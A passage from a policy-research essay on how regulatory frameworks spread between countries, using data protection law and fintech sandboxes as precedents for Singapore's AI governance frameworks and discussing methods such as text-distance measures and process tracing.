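|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 3 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Pairs of words | 1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Runs of three words | 0 | 4 | 1.0 |

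These values measure different things, so none of them is the correct one. Comparing single words shows whether two texts share a vocabulary, which any two documents about AI will do to some extent. It also ignores order, so "humans oversee machines" and "machines oversee humans" have a distance of zero. Longer shared sequences are better evidence of copying, since two drafters working separately are unlikely to write the same ten words in a row. But a drafter who changes one word in every line can hide nearly all of the copying.

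A difference in length between two texts also distorts the Jaccard distance. Suppose a ministry publishes a short guide made up entirely of passages from a framework ten times as long. The two texts share a tenth of their combined sequences, so the distance is 0.9, which makes them look almost independent. A researcher who suspects this should also calculate the share of the shorter text that appears in the longer one, which here is 100%.

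Cosine distance deals with some of these problems by taking into account how often each word occurs. The researcher turns each text into a list of word counts, multiplies the two lists together word by word, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths (a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts). Subtracting the result from 1 gives the distance, which for the two phrases above is 1 − 3/(2 × 2), or 0.25. The advantage is clearer with longer texts. If one framework uses "risk" nine times and "growth" once, and another does the reverse, their Jaccard distance on those two words is zero, while their cosine distance is about 0.78. Only the proportions matter, so a long text and a short one with the same emphasis have a small cosine distance. Researchers often give less weight to words that appear in every document, such as "AI". They can also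 apply cosine distance to a language model's numerical representations of meaning, which pick up paraphrases but make it harder to tell copying from agreement.

The distance between two texts cannot show who copied whom, because it is the same in both directions. Publication dates help, but drafts circulate before publication. A common source would also make the distance small. If two governments each quote the OECD's principles at length, their frameworks will resemble each other even if neither has read the other's. Researchers can account for this by collecting the likely common sources, removing the passages that both texts share with them, and measuring again. Researchers have measured distances between data protection laws, and a comparison of Singapore's framework with ASEAN's guide would need the same precaution.

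One jurisdiction can influence another without their texts sharing much wording. If a regulator dropped a planned statute after learning from Singapore, there would be no text to compare, and translation breaks up word sequences even when a drafter copies every idea. Distinctive provisions survive translation better. Zhang looks for EU influence on foreign privacy laws partly by checking for rules that the EU introduced, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach. Drafters working independently might well require prompt reporting, but they would be less likely to choose exactly 72 hours.

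Occasionally a text itself shows that it was copied. Gilardi recounts an example from J. C. Sharman's research on national blacklists of tax havens, in which Venezuela copied Mexico's law. The Venezuelan text referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature and to the Mexican constitution. Venezuela also blacklisted itself, because it had been on Mexico's list.

### Process tracing

In process tracing, a researcher follows a single decision through its documents and the people who took part in it, looking for evidence that would be likely if one explanation were true and unlikely if the others were.

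Some evidence distinguishes copying from coincidence much better than other evidence. As an example with invented numbers, if one copied text in twenty keeps an obvious error from the original, and one independent text in ten thousand contains the same error, finding it multiplies the odds of copying by 500. Not finding it changes the odds very little, because 95% of copied texts don't have it either. Researchers call such evidence a "smoking gun". A minister's praise for Singapore is much weaker evidence, since visiting ministers praise their hosts whether or not they intend to copy them. Other evidence can only rule out a source. If a British draft used a phrase six months before anyone in Singapore wrote it down, the phrase did not come from Singapore.

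Starke's best example comes from Kurt Weyland's research on pension reform in Latin America, where several of Chile's neighbours followed it in privatising pensions. Weyland interviewed the officials involved. Helga Salinas, budget director at Bolivia's finance ministry, had heard José Piñera, the architect of the Chilean reform, speak at a business conference and then questioned him over lunch. She described the meeting as the turning point, and Chilean experts advised on the Bolivian project for years afterwards. Weyland also found that in most of the countries the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund supported the reforms only after they were under way, which is evidence against coercion as the starting point. Brazil and Costa Rica also studied the Chilean model but chose less radical reforms. Counting only meetings and citations would not have distinguished them from Bolivia.

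The method can sometimes also distinguish between the routes. Gilardi describes Katja Biedenkopf's study of how EU environmental law affected American states. In Washington State, legislators took general concepts from the EU, and many people involved knew the European rules well, which Biedenkopf read as learning. Californian policymakers wanted to lead the country by following the EU's example but paid less attention to the content of its laws, which looked more like emulation.

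In the case of the British agency that uses the phrase "human over the loop", a researcher would look for the first draft that contains it, then check meeting records, consultation responses and footnotes to see whether the drafters had read Singapore's framework by that date. Writers on autonomous weapons were distinguishing humans "in", "on" and "out of" the loop years before 2020, and the EU's expert group on AI used "on the loop" in its 2019 guidelines. "Over the loop" is rarer, so it is better evidence of borrowing from Singapore than "in the loop" would be. This could establish the weak claim, that the agency borrowed a phrase. For the strong claim, the researcher would also need an earlier draft with a different standard of oversight, and some reason to think the agency would otherwise have kept that standard.

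That last step is a counterfactual, and Starke thinks researchers should make such reasoning explicit more often. Andrew Karch used it implicitly in a study that found similar bills in five policy areas appearing almost simultaneously in Massachusetts, Oregon and Virginia, three very different states. Karch compared the timing with national debates and found that the bills followed a rise in federal attention to each subject. Without that comparison, the bills might have looked like evidence that the three states were copying one another.

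Process tracing is better at showing that influence occurred than at explaining why. Starke quotes an objection from Lee and Strang's study of public employment cuts that a researcher can prove Australia copied a British civil service reform without learning whether the reason was colonial history, trade, rivalry or something else. Several mechanisms may also operate at once. Policy & Politics (2026) describes research by Münch that found this in the spread across Europe of schemes to help migrants return home voluntarily, where the mechanisms included competition between organisations and the sharing of expertise through transnational networks.

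Officials can be misleading too. Some hide a foreign source to take credit for a reform, and others may exaggerate one to make their proposal look tested. If they are interviewed ten years later, they may also misremember. Still, asking the people involved is one of the few direct ways to observe influence, and researchers don't do it often. Matthews and Boehmke (2026), in *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*, reviewed 79 articles on the adoption or spread of policies published since 2000 in the leading journal on American state politics. Thirty contained no measure of one government's influence on another, and only ten focused on testing the mechanisms. The more direct studies included surveys that asked officials which other states they relied on for information.

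### Why voluntary texts are harder to study than laws

Unlike a law, which passes on a specific date, a voluntary framework may have a launch, a consultation draft, a final text and several revisions. A researcher using event-history analysis has to choose one of these as the date of adoption, and that choice can reverse the apparent direction of influence. For example, a country that issued guidance in March 2024, between the draft and final versions of Singapore's generative AI framework, would appear to follow Singapore if the draft counts as adoption and to lead it if the final text does.

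There are also few cases. Southeast Asia has eleven countries and there are four major regulators, both well below the about 20 adoptions at which Mallinson and Jansa's estimates began to settle. They also point out that no large international dataset matches the one for American states, so researchers can't easily enlarge the sample by pooling AI guidance with hundreds of other policies. Process tracing is therefore the main tool for studying the major regulators, and text distance is useful mostly for finding passages worth tracing.

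Voluntary frameworks also leave fewer records of their origins than legislation does. A bill usually passes through committees that publish amendments and debates, and opponents have a reason to say in public where it came from. A ministry can publish guidance without any of this. If it held a public consultation, the responses may be the only record of which foreign models anyone considered.

Governments that adopted nothing are the hardest to study. A parliament that rejects a bill leaves a record of the vote, but when an official reads Singapore's framework and decides that it wouldn't work at home, nobody outside the ministry finds out. Researchers who study only published frameworks miss these cases, which makes Singapore's framework look more influential than it is. Mallinson and Jansa discuss a similar "pro-innovation bias" in research on American laws, where scholars mostly study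 policies that many states adopted. To correct for it, researchers would have to interview officials in countries that published nothing and ask what they had read. Refusals with clear reasons would be particularly useful, because an official who rejected Singapore's approach after studying its results has learned from it as much as one who copied it.

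## What does the spread of data protection law show?

Governments have been copying one another's privacy rules, both voluntary and binding, for more than fifty years, so these rules are a useful precedent for AI frameworks. There are also enough of them to analyze statistically. Greenleaf (2025), in *172 Countries with Data Privacy Laws*, counts 172 national laws by March 2025, beginning with Sweden's in 1973. An average of 3.3 countries a year passed their first law over that period, and 5.4 a year have done so since 2020.

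Other counts differ. Simpson's *Notes on the updated Global Privacy Law and DPA Directory* finds that 179 of 240 jurisdictions, with about 80% of the world's people, have data protection frameworks. An earlier edition of the directory, Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey's *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*, counted 144 countries and covered laws up to late 2024. At Greenleaf's rate, governments would need more than six years to pass 35 more laws, so most of the gap between the editions must come from what the compilers chose to count. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf (2025) judges for the first time that revisions of existing laws matter more than new laws. A study that records only each country's first adoption would miss those revisions.

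### From voluntary guidelines to binding law

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its privacy guidelines in 1980. The guidelines advise organisations to limit the personal data they collect, state its purpose in advance and let people see and correct their own records. Four months later the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the EU, opened Convention 108, a treaty on the same subject, for signature. The EU wrote similar principles into binding law with its Data Protection Directive of 1995, which each member state had to turn into national legislation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018 and applies to organisations directly.

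| Text | Year | Legal force | What an outside country or company gains by following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Guidelines | 1980 | None | Reputation, easier cooperation |
| Convention 108 | 1981 | Binds countries that ratify it | Freer data flows with other parties |
| EU Directive | 1995 | Binds EU member states | Personal data from the EU, if the EU finds the protection adequate |
| APEC Cross-Border Privacy Rules | 2011 | None until a company signs up | A certificate that some Asia-Pacific governments recognise |
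| GDPR | 2016, in force from 2018 | Binds organisations, with fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is greater | Personal data from the EU, on stricter terms |
| ASEAN Model Contractual Clauses | 2021 | None until companies put them in a contract | A ready-made contract |

The OECD Guidelines influenced some national laws. The preamble to Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 refers to the OECD's recommendation, and Zhang reports that Japan's early rules and Hong Kong's 1996 privacy ordinance also drew on the Guidelines. Some of the people who wrote the Guidelines then worked on the laws. Michael Kirby, the Australian judge who chaired the OECD's expert group, also led the law reform commission that proposed Australia's privacy legislation. Masao Horibe, a Japanese member of the group, was a key figure in drafting Japan's 2003 privacy law and later chaired the country's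 privacy regulator. These cases of socialisation are good evidence that a text without legal force can shape binding law.

The Guidelines had much less influence on whether and when a country legislated, because they gave governments a model for a law but many still had no pressing reason to pass one. Italy and Greece belonged to the OECD, yet neither had a general data protection law in 1995, fifteen years after the Guidelines. Both passed one within two years of the directive. Japan took 23 years to extend its rules to private firms, and the United States, which had also endorsed the Guidelines, went more than four decades without a general federal privacy law.

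Newer voluntary instruments have had the same difficulty. Under the Cross-Border Privacy Rules of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, a company pays an outside body to certify its privacy practices. After a decade, only a few dozen companies had been certified. The EU-US Privacy Shield was also voluntary for American companies, but joining it gave them a legal basis for receiving personal data from Europe. More than 5,000 had joined by 2020, when the EU's highest court struck it down. Privacy Shield was also cheaper to join because companies could certify themselves, but the legal basis for receiving data probably accounts for much of the difference in uptake.

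The EU has also limited the use of APEC certification. When it approved Japan's privacy law in 2019, it ruled out the certification as a basis for transferring European data from Japan to other countries. The EU has been more receptive to ASEAN's model clauses. The European Commission and ASEAN published a joint guide that compares these voluntary clauses with the EU's binding standard clauses. The guide saves work for a company that uses both, but a company that signs only the ASEAN clauses still fails to meet EU law.

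### What the EU could offer in return

The EU had a reward that the OECD lacked, the adequacy decision. This is a finding by the European Commission that a foreign country protects personal data well enough for companies to send data there without further formalities. *Global Data Privacy* (Schwartz, 2019) traces it to a compromise. Before 1995, many European countries allowed exports of personal data only to places with "equivalent" protection. The 1995 directive kept that standard among EU members but required only "adequate" protection, a looser standard, from other countries. It also let regulators block transfers to countries that fell short.

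Before adopting an adequacy decision under the GDPR, the Commission examines a country's laws, its respect for human rights and how its regulator works in practice. It then publishes a proposal, gets an opinion from the board of European data protection authorities and obtains the approval of member states' representatives. If the Commission refuses, companies can still transfer data to the country under standard contract clauses or under internal rules that European regulators have approved. These arrangements take money and lawyers' time, and an adequacy decision removes the need for them.

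The EU is open about wanting others to follow it. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), which is critical of the EU's influence, quotes Věra Jourová, then the EU's justice commissioner, as saying when the GDPR took effect, "We want to set the global standard". A researcher trying to prove coercion could document the stronger party, its intention and its means of pressure.

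Japan's case shows how the pressure worked. In 2014 Greenleaf titled a chapter on Japanese privacy law "The Illusion of Protection". The next year Japan heavily amended the law, widening the definition of sensitive data, strengthening individuals' rights and its regulator's powers, and restricting exports of personal data much as the EU does. Talks on adequacy began in January 2017, and the Commission approved Japan two years later. Japan approved the EU in return, the first time such recognition was mutual. Schwartz, who disputes that the EU imposes its rules unilaterally, stresses how much the two sides negotiated and that they concluded a large trade agreement alongside.

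Japan limited the burden of some of its concessions to the EU by applying them only to data from Europe. At the EU's request, its regulator issued supplementary rules that treat a person's sexual orientation or trade union membership as sensitive if the information came from the EU. The same information about a Japanese customer, collected in Japan, does not get this protection. If Japanese officials had come to believe that this information needed special care, they would presumably have protected it for their own citizens too.

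Zhang nevertheless attributes Japan's convergence mainly to socialisation. Zhang checks Japanese and Singaporean rules for 28 kinds of provision at three dates and counts the European elements each country newly adopted.

| | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 3 (by 2005) | 12 (by 2016) | 2 (by 2022) |
| Singapore | 4 (by 2002) | 3 (by 2013) | 2 (by 2022) |

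Japan adopted most of its European elements before the GDPR applied and before the adequacy talks opened, after decades of work in the OECD and regular meetings with the EU. This timing fits socialisation, but it also fits anticipation of a reward. Zhang reports that Japan set up an independent privacy regulator partly to meet the EU's adequacy criteria, and trade negotiations with the EU had been under way since 2013. Zhang also counts trade restrictions on countries that don't comply as a sign of pressure, and a threat to block data transfers is very similar. Socialisation may explain why Japanese officials found European rules sensible, but the evidence does not show that they would have amended the law in 2015 without the prospect of easier data flows.

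Singapore's case is better evidence about what causes adoption, because its contacts with the EU multiplied after 2010 but the number of European elements it adopted did not rise. If meetings had been the cause, that number should have risen too. Zhang instead points to competition. Hong Kong, a rival trading hub, passed its privacy ordinance in 1996. In 2002 a Singaporean advisory committee warned that the existing e-commerce code took no account of the EU's restrictions on data exports, which could put local businesses at a disadvantage. The committee responded with a voluntary code written with the directive's adequacy rule in mind, and Singapore replaced it with a statute ten years later. Singapore's voluntary privacy code was therefore a response to existing, binding EU law rather than an influence on the EU.

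Zhang's counts also depend heavily on judgment. Japan and Singapore both had rules from the beginning on people's access to their own data, but Zhang counts Japan's later revision as a European element and never counts Singapore's rules. Some of the elements may not be distinctively European. Limits on the purpose and amount of data collection, two of Singapore's four early adoptions, resemble principles in the OECD Guidelines, and Zhang credits the EU with ideas from Convention 108, which the Council of Europe wrote. The OECD could be a common source for some of the apparent EU influence, although Europeans had a large part in drafting the Guidelines.

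None of this explains why so many countries passed such laws without receiving an adequacy decision. In 2019 only twelve places had full adequacy decisions, several of them small territories such as Jersey and the Faroe Islands. By then Greenleaf had counted 120 countries with European-style laws. Some of the others may have hoped for a decision, or wanted to make ordinary transfers easier. CEPA, a think tank that maps the GDPR's spread, thinks countries adopted similar rules partly to keep data flowing with Europe and partly because they shared Europe's concerns. CEPA also lists Albania, whose 2024 law states that it aligns with the GDPR, but Albania wants to join the EU and would have to adopt the regulation anyway.

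Corning (2024), in *The diffusion of data privacy laws in Southeast Asia*, gives more weight to shared concerns. The study covers the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which have all passed or updated laws with provisions that match the GDPR. Corning distinguishes "problematisation", in which a government comes to see something as a problem that needs a law, from "scripting", in which officials draft the text. The GDPR was the obvious model for scripting, but Corning finds that problematisation had domestic causes, above all the rapid move of daily life online and growing threats to data security. Comparing only the wording of the laws would show the EU's influence but miss the domestic reasons for passing them.

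### Do the texts show copying without learning?

McNicholas and Crum (2024) made the largest comparison of wording, measuring text distances between data protection laws around the world. In *The Political Economy of Data Protection Laws*, a set of slides from a talk, they conclude that the laws are growing more alike and that near-copies are more common than ever before. They also conclude that the laws spread mostly through another mechanism, emulation, in which governments copy one another without waiting for results, rather than through learning.

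A distance of 0.4 is hard to interpret by itself, so McNicholas and Crum first measured pairs of texts whose relationship they already knew. The last column briefly explains each pair.

| Pair of texts | Jaccard distance | Cosine distance | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's Companies Act of 1956 and Britain's of 1948 | 0.541 | 0.147 | Known copying |
| Singapore's corporate governance code of 2001 and Britain's of 2000 | 0.632 | 0.162 | Known influence |
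| Average pair of data protection laws | 0.752 | 0.386 | To be explained |
| US Copyright Act of 1790 and Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710 | 0.768 | 0.420 | Known influence |
| Italy's 1988 rule on hearsay evidence and the American rules | 0.921 | 0.710 | Known influence |
| American and German tax rules on charities | 0.926 | 0.795 | Unrelated |

On this scale, two data protection laws are on average slightly more alike than the first American copyright act and the British statute it was modelled on. That is striking for an average that includes laws from every continent and several decades. The scale is less reliable at high distances. The Italian evidence rule, which had an American model, has almost the same Jaccard distance as two unrelated tax rules. A high distance therefore cannot rule out influence, especially across languages. Each point on the scale also rests on a single pair.

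To find out why the laws are alike, McNicholas and Crum compared them with gaming compacts, which are gambling agreements between American states and Native American tribes, and with bills of rights from countries with a shared legal origin.

| | Data protection laws | Gaming compacts | Bills of rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine distance | 0.386 | 0.422 | 0.604 |
| Average Jaccard distance | 0.752 | 0.824 | 0.840 |
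| Pairs with a cosine distance below 0.2 | 1.39% | 7.4% | 0% |
| Pairs with a Jaccard distance below 0.69 | 14.06% | 12.6% | 0% |
| Average years between the texts in the four most similar pairs (cosine) | 3.5 | 8.75 | 28 |
| The same, by Jaccard distance | 3.5 | 8.5 | 38.5 |

The argument for emulation depends mainly on how few years separate similar laws. A government that waited to see how a law worked would probably copy it late, but the most similar data protection laws are only 3.5 years apart. If countries had passed their laws evenly over the 52 years since 1973, two laws picked at random would be about 17 years apart.

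McNicholas and Crum add that the adoption of data protection laws has rarely paused. They classify 13.5% of the period as "stasis", compared with 75.7% for gaming compacts and 52.0% for systems that hospitals use to classify patients. The slides do not define stasis, but McNicholas and Crum seem to reason that governments waiting for evidence would leave long gaps between adoptions.

The gap of 3.5 years has other possible causes. The simplest is that drafters in the same period had the same models available. A law from 2010 is likely to resemble others based on the 1995 directive, and a law from 2020 to resemble others based on the GDPR. Similar laws would then be close in date even if every government had studied the evidence carefully before choosing its model. The average also comes from only four of the 10,878 possible pairs among the laws of the study's 148 adopters. A better test would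 compare the gap between similar laws with the gap between dissimilar laws from the same years.

Competition and EU pressure would also produce short gaps. If a country passes a privacy law to win data-processing business, a rival neighbour has reason to respond at once. If the EU tightens its conditions for receiving data, dozens of governments face the same problem within the same few years. Learning can be quick too, since a country that copies a neighbour's two-year-old text may be relying on what it knows about twenty years of European experience.

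The near-copies are mixed evidence on whether governments copied data protection laws with unusual haste. By the Jaccard measure, there are slightly more near-copies among data protection laws than among gaming compacts, but by the cosine measure there are only about a fifth as many. Unusual haste should produce more near-copies by both measures.

McNicholas and Crum report that laws cluster by region more than they converge on the directive or the GDPR. For example, the slides show that Antigua and Barbuda and Barbados list nearly the same legal grounds for using personal data, including "to administer justice", and that Zimbabwe has no counterpart to the EU's duty to assess the impact of risky projects. This regional clustering counts against direct EU pressure, because a government that wanted to impress the Commission would have good reason to stay close to the European text rather than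 its neighbour's simplified version.

But the Caribbean example also illustrates Galton's problem. Administering justice is not in the GDPR's list of grounds, but it appears next to functions conferred by law in Britain's Data Protection Act of 1998, which put the EU directive into British law. Drafters in the two former British colonies could easily have used the British act without looking at each other's work. The influence would then have run from Brussels through London to the Caribbean, and comparing only the two islands' laws would not reveal that.

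McNicholas and Crum's figures are good evidence that governments copy data protection laws, but only weak evidence of why they do. Emulation is probably part of the explanation, because a small ministry that needs a privacy law has little reason to write its own definitions, whatever persuaded it to legislate.

### Did companies carry the rules abroad?

Under the theory of the Brussels effect, EU rules can also spread without foreign governments acting, because companies find it cheaper to treat all customers alike. Privacy was supposed to be the clearest example. When the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018, Google and Facebook announced changes for users everywhere.

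Frankenreiter, in *The Missing "California Effect" in Data Privacy Law*, tested whether they were typical. The title refers to an older version of the same theory, in which carmakers build every car to California's strict emission standards. Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 696 websites weekly from November 2017 to October 2019. Of these, 357 were popular sites in the United States and the rest were aimed at users in Germany or Britain.

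In the two weeks around 25 May 2018, the American sites added almost 20% new text to their policies on average, far more than in any other fortnight. But 37% added nothing between April and July, and only 18% changed as much as Google and Facebook did. The American policies grew by about 16.5%, compared with 65% for the European ones.

A rewritten privacy policy also did not necessarily give Americans new rights. Frankenreiter had people score the April and October 2018 policies of 246 sites, giving each policy from 0 to 9 for the GDPR requirements it met. The European sites' average rose from 1.57 in April to 6.13 in October. In October, the 150 American sites averaged 2.98 for their promises to Europeans and 1.23 for their promises to Americans, and only ten met more than half of the requirements for American users. Of the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies, 52 gave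 Europeans better terms than Americans. Airbnb's April 2018 policy let any user ask the company to erase personal information. By January 2019 it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

Frankenreiter then asked what distinguished the sites that treated everyone alike. Larger sites were more likely to apply one standard, and the share of European visitors made no significant difference. If companies had been avoiding the cost of running two systems, a single standard should have been more common among sites with many European visitors and among small sites, which have fewer users over whom to spread the cost. Dating and adult sites were the most likely of all to apply one standard. In Frankenreiter's model, an online shop with 22 million monthly visits and a tenth of its users in the EU has a 23.5% chance of having a single, stronger policy, compared with 80.6% for a dating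 or adult site of the same size. The model includes only 70 sites, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the pattern suggests that companies extended European rights where customers worry about privacy, or perhaps where a very large company hoped to persuade American politicians that new laws were unnecessary.

Privacy policies are an imperfect measure of what companies do. Frankenreiter notes that companies can easily limit a right to deletion to Europeans, while a redesigned website tends to change for everyone. Another study found that sites outside the GDPR's reach also cut their use of third-party services, though by less than European sites did. *Cost-Based California Effects*, the version of Frankenreiter's study published in 2022, covers 693 websites and reaches the same main conclusion. Despite the EU's huge market and heavy fines, the GDPR changed what most American sites promised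 Europeans but left most of their promises to Americans unchanged.

### What carries over to AI frameworks

Japan, in its supplementary rules, and Airbnb, in its deletion policy, each accepted a European rule for European data and kept their own approach for everyone else. Governments and companies complied to gain access to the EU market, but often only as far as the EU could require. Singapore has no counterpart to the adequacy decision, so it cannot obtain even that much compliance with its AI framework. Experience with the APEC certificates suggests that most companies will not join a voluntary scheme that offers them so little.

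A voluntary text can still supply the wording once a government has its own reason to act. The OECD Guidelines did this for Australia, and the GDPR did it for much of Southeast Asia, where its convenience as a draft may have mattered more than its legal force inside the EU. Schwartz thinks that the EU's model spread partly because a single law covering both government and business is easy for other countries to adopt. EU lawmakers had chosen that form to harmonise their own members' rules, without thinking of export. An AI framework that a ministry can adopt in sections is similarly easy to adopt. But the countries that most need a ready draft are those with few drafters, and the major regulators have plenty of drafters. This evidence suggests that Singapore's wording will appear in neighbouring countries' guidance well before it appears in an American or European rule.

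Large regulators do borrow, though. Schwartz notes that the EU drew on privacy innovations from outside its borders. The duty to report data breaches is one likely example, since California passed the first law requiring this in 2002, long before the GDPR.

The GDPR's requirement of "data protection by design" is a closer parallel to Singapore's situation. Ann Cavoukian, the privacy commissioner of the Canadian province of Ontario, developed the idea in the 1990s, after her office had worked with the Dutch privacy authority on related technology. She promoted it to other privacy commissioners, whose international conference endorsed it in 2010, and the EU made it law in 2016. Ontario had no means of pressing the EU to adopt the idea and offered no market access in return. It had a clear concept with a memorable name, a European partner from the start, and a forum of specialists who advised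 their own governments. Singapore can reproduce all three. Its working groups with larger regulators are a more promising way to do so than its launches at Davos.

Japan did not extend privacy law to private companies until 23 years after the OECD adopted its Guidelines, and Cavoukian's idea took about two decades to reach the GDPR. Singapore published its first AI framework in 2019, and seven years later no major regulator's law includes a provision from it. Going by the privacy cases, that delay is roughly normal even for a framework that eventually succeeds. The wait may be shorter for AI, because governments are writing AI rules faster than they wrote privacy rules.

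## What does the spread of fintech sandboxes show?

Financial regulators in more than 50 countries announced regulatory sandboxes within about four years, mainly for fintech, meaning financial services built on new technology. A sandbox lets firms test a product under supervision, for a limited time and with relaxed rules. No treaty or trade agreement required sandboxes, and no government could reward countries for adopting them in the way the EU could let personal data flow to countries that copied its privacy law. Sandboxes are therefore the nearest precedent for voluntary AI frameworks, although a sandbox gives firms something concrete, such as permission to trade on a small scale, while an AI framework gives them only advice.

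### From application to exit

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, published its plan, *Regulatory sandbox*, in November 2015 and opened the scheme to applications in June 2016. According to the plan, a start-up normally needs authorisation before it can sell a financial product, so it may face large costs before it knows whether anyone wants it. Investors also can't tell how the regulator will treat the firm, so they offer less money or none.

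A start-up whose software gives investment advice, for example, must send the FCA a proposal showing that the product belongs in financial services, is new, should benefit consumers and needs a sandbox test. The firm must also show that it has studied the rules and the risks. If the FCA accepts, a case officer agrees with the firm on the limits of the test, what the firm will measure and report, and how it will protect customers. For automated advice, the FCA suggested that human advisers review each recommendation before any transaction goes ahead.

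The FCA then chooses a legal tool. A new firm usually gets a restricted authorisation, with requirements scaled to the test, and can trade only up to the volumes in its testing plan. A fully authorised firm may get guidance on how the rules apply, a letter promising no enforcement action over the test, or a waiver of a particular rule. The FCA could not waive rules that came from EU law, which still bound Britain at the time.

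After about six months of testing, the firm sends the FCA a final report and decides whether to launch. A firm with a restricted authorisation asks the FCA to lift the restrictions instead of reapplying. Every firm also needs a plan for closing the test early, and one firm used its plan when too few customers signed up. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), 146 firms applied in the first two rounds. The FCA accepted 50, and 41 had tested or were still testing by October 2017.

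The idea came partly from the United States. The FCA's plan cited a similar policy on no-action letters at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) traces sandboxes in financial regulation to Project Catalyst, which the CFPB launched in 2012. But the FCA popularized the name, which it borrowed from software developers, who run suspicious code in an isolated "sandbox" where it can't damage anything.

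### Who followed, and how fast

By spring 2020 the World Bank had found 73 fintech sandboxes, announced or operating, in 57 countries. About 70% were in emerging and developing economies. East Asia and the Pacific had the most of any region, closely followed by Europe and Central Asia.

Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore, Abu Dhabi and Australia were the first to follow, all in 2016. Several of these places compete to be financial centres, so competition may explain why they followed. The FCA had also been promoting its work abroad. On the day it published its sandbox plan, one of its directors, Christopher Woolard, gave a speech in Hong Kong about the agency's support for innovation, according to an FCA press release (2015).

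The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) opened a consultation on a "regulatory sandbox" on 6 June 2016, the same month that Britain's FCA took its first applications. MAS (2016) invited firms to bring in their products without waiting for the final rules. It planned to judge them on innovation and on benefit to consumers or the industry, much as the FCA did. It also asked whether the firm intended to launch more widely in Singapore and was able to, a natural question for a regulator in a small market that wants firms to stay. When MAS issued the final guidelines on 16 November, it said that they drew on the consultation and on the first applications it had received.

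MAS very probably took the idea from the FCA, although it did not mention the FCA in either announcement. The two agencies had signed a fintech cooperation agreement in May 2016, less than a month before the consultation, and MAS used the FCA's distinctive name for the scheme seven months after the FCA had published it. Counting only citations would miss this link. Singapore then began promoting the idea itself. MAS helped to found the ASEAN Financial Innovation Network, whose online platform lets banks and fintech firms in the region try out products together, though without relaxing any rules.

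### Why some governments adopted and others didn't

Tsang and Chen (2022), in *Understanding policy diffusion mechanism of financial regulatory innovation*, examined how Taiwan became the first civil-law country to pass a new law for a sandbox. They found that financial regulators, legislators, government-backed fintech hubs, private institutions and foreign regulators all took part in the adoption, and that competition, learning and emulation each played a role. Earlier adopters supplied models and sometimes helped directly to enact the scheme.

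The finding about direct help is the most useful one for a country like Singapore, because a small state can lend officials to another government as easily as a large one can. The finding about mechanisms is harder to use, because Taiwan is a single case of adoption, and all three mechanisms could be present there without each being necessary. Tsang and Chen also stress that the groups involved broadly agreed that they wanted a sandbox, despite their conflicting interests. Foreign influence may matter less where domestic support is already that strong.

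Among the Baltic states, Lithuania adopted a fintech sandbox in 2018 and Latvia in 2021, but Estonia did not. In *To sandbox or not to sandbox?*, Raudla, Juuse and colleagues (2025) studied political, legal, administrative and economic explanations for these decisions. An earlier version by Kuokstis and Raudla drew on policy documents and interviews with policymakers, and also covered Finland, which had not adopted a sandbox either. Raudla and colleagues attribute the decisions mainly to policy entrepreneurs (people who push a proposal through), diffusion from abroad, and officials' beliefs about what the law allowed and what their agencies could manage.

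Much of the law in question was EU law, which bound all three Baltic states. If officials in one country thought it left room for a sandbox and officials in another didn't, interpretation probably mattered as much as the legal texts. Estonia is well known for digital government, but having neighbours with sandboxes and meeting them regularly in EU bodies were not enough for it to adopt one. It did later present a broader framework for legal exemptions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia opens Latitude59 with sandbox framework for legal exemptions*.

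Officials can also borrow the reasons for a policy. *Open for Business* (Just, Sivertsen and Lewin, 2024) examines the arguments made for sandboxes in the United Kingdom, Singapore and Denmark, using media articles, policy documents and political speeches. It finds much the same reasoning in each country, that innovation increases competition and competition produces growth. The paper criticises this reasoning because it turns financial regulators into promoters of the industry they supervise. The similarity suggests diffusion, but a common source could also explain it, since finance ministries had been arguing that competition brings growth for decades before anyone proposed a sandbox.

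A researcher could test these explanations on many countries at once, since there are 57 adopters and Mallinson and Jansa's estimates began to settle at roughly 20. Nobody seems to have run an event-history model on sandboxes. The nearest substitute is qualitative comparative analysis, in which the researcher marks each condition, such as a strong regulator, as present or absent in each country, then looks for combinations that adopters share and non-adopters lack.

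*Choosing Not to Experiment* (2026) applies this method to 30 EU and European Economic Area countries, 11 of which have a sandbox. No condition came close to being necessary or sufficient for adoption. Six of the 11 adopters had the same measured conditions as at least one country without a sandbox, and Latvia and Lithuania were the only adopters whose conditions matched each other's. Non-adoption was easier to explain. Countries without sandboxes tended either to help fintech firms in other ways already or to lack the administrative conditions to run a sandbox. Germany's central bank and financial regulator, for example, belong to a European network of over 35 schemes for helping innovators, many of which are advice centres rather than sandboxes.

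If domestic conditions don't distinguish the countries that adopted sandboxes from those that didn't, influence from abroad becomes a more plausible explanation, but so do chance and conditions that nobody measured. Krištopaitis's 2025 Lithuanian master's thesis, *Tarp inovacijų ir reguliavimo*, applied the same method to EU members and did find that institutions and market conditions mattered. After looking at the countries that didn't fit this pattern, Krištopaitis suggested that some governments may see sandboxes as fashionable or ineffective.

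The two studies may also differ because there is no agreed definition of a sandbox. *Choosing Not to Experiment* separates supervised live tests from advice schemes and legal exemptions that use the same label. By contrast, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists at least 17 EU members with working fintech sandboxes in 2024, including Estonia, which would remove the Baltic puzzle.

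### Did regulators wait for results?

The dates can be used to test whether governments learned from outcomes. The test compares the World Bank's yearly figures, which add up to 72 and not 73, with the main evidence regulators could have read at the time.

| Period | New sandboxes | Main published evidence of results |
|---|---|---|
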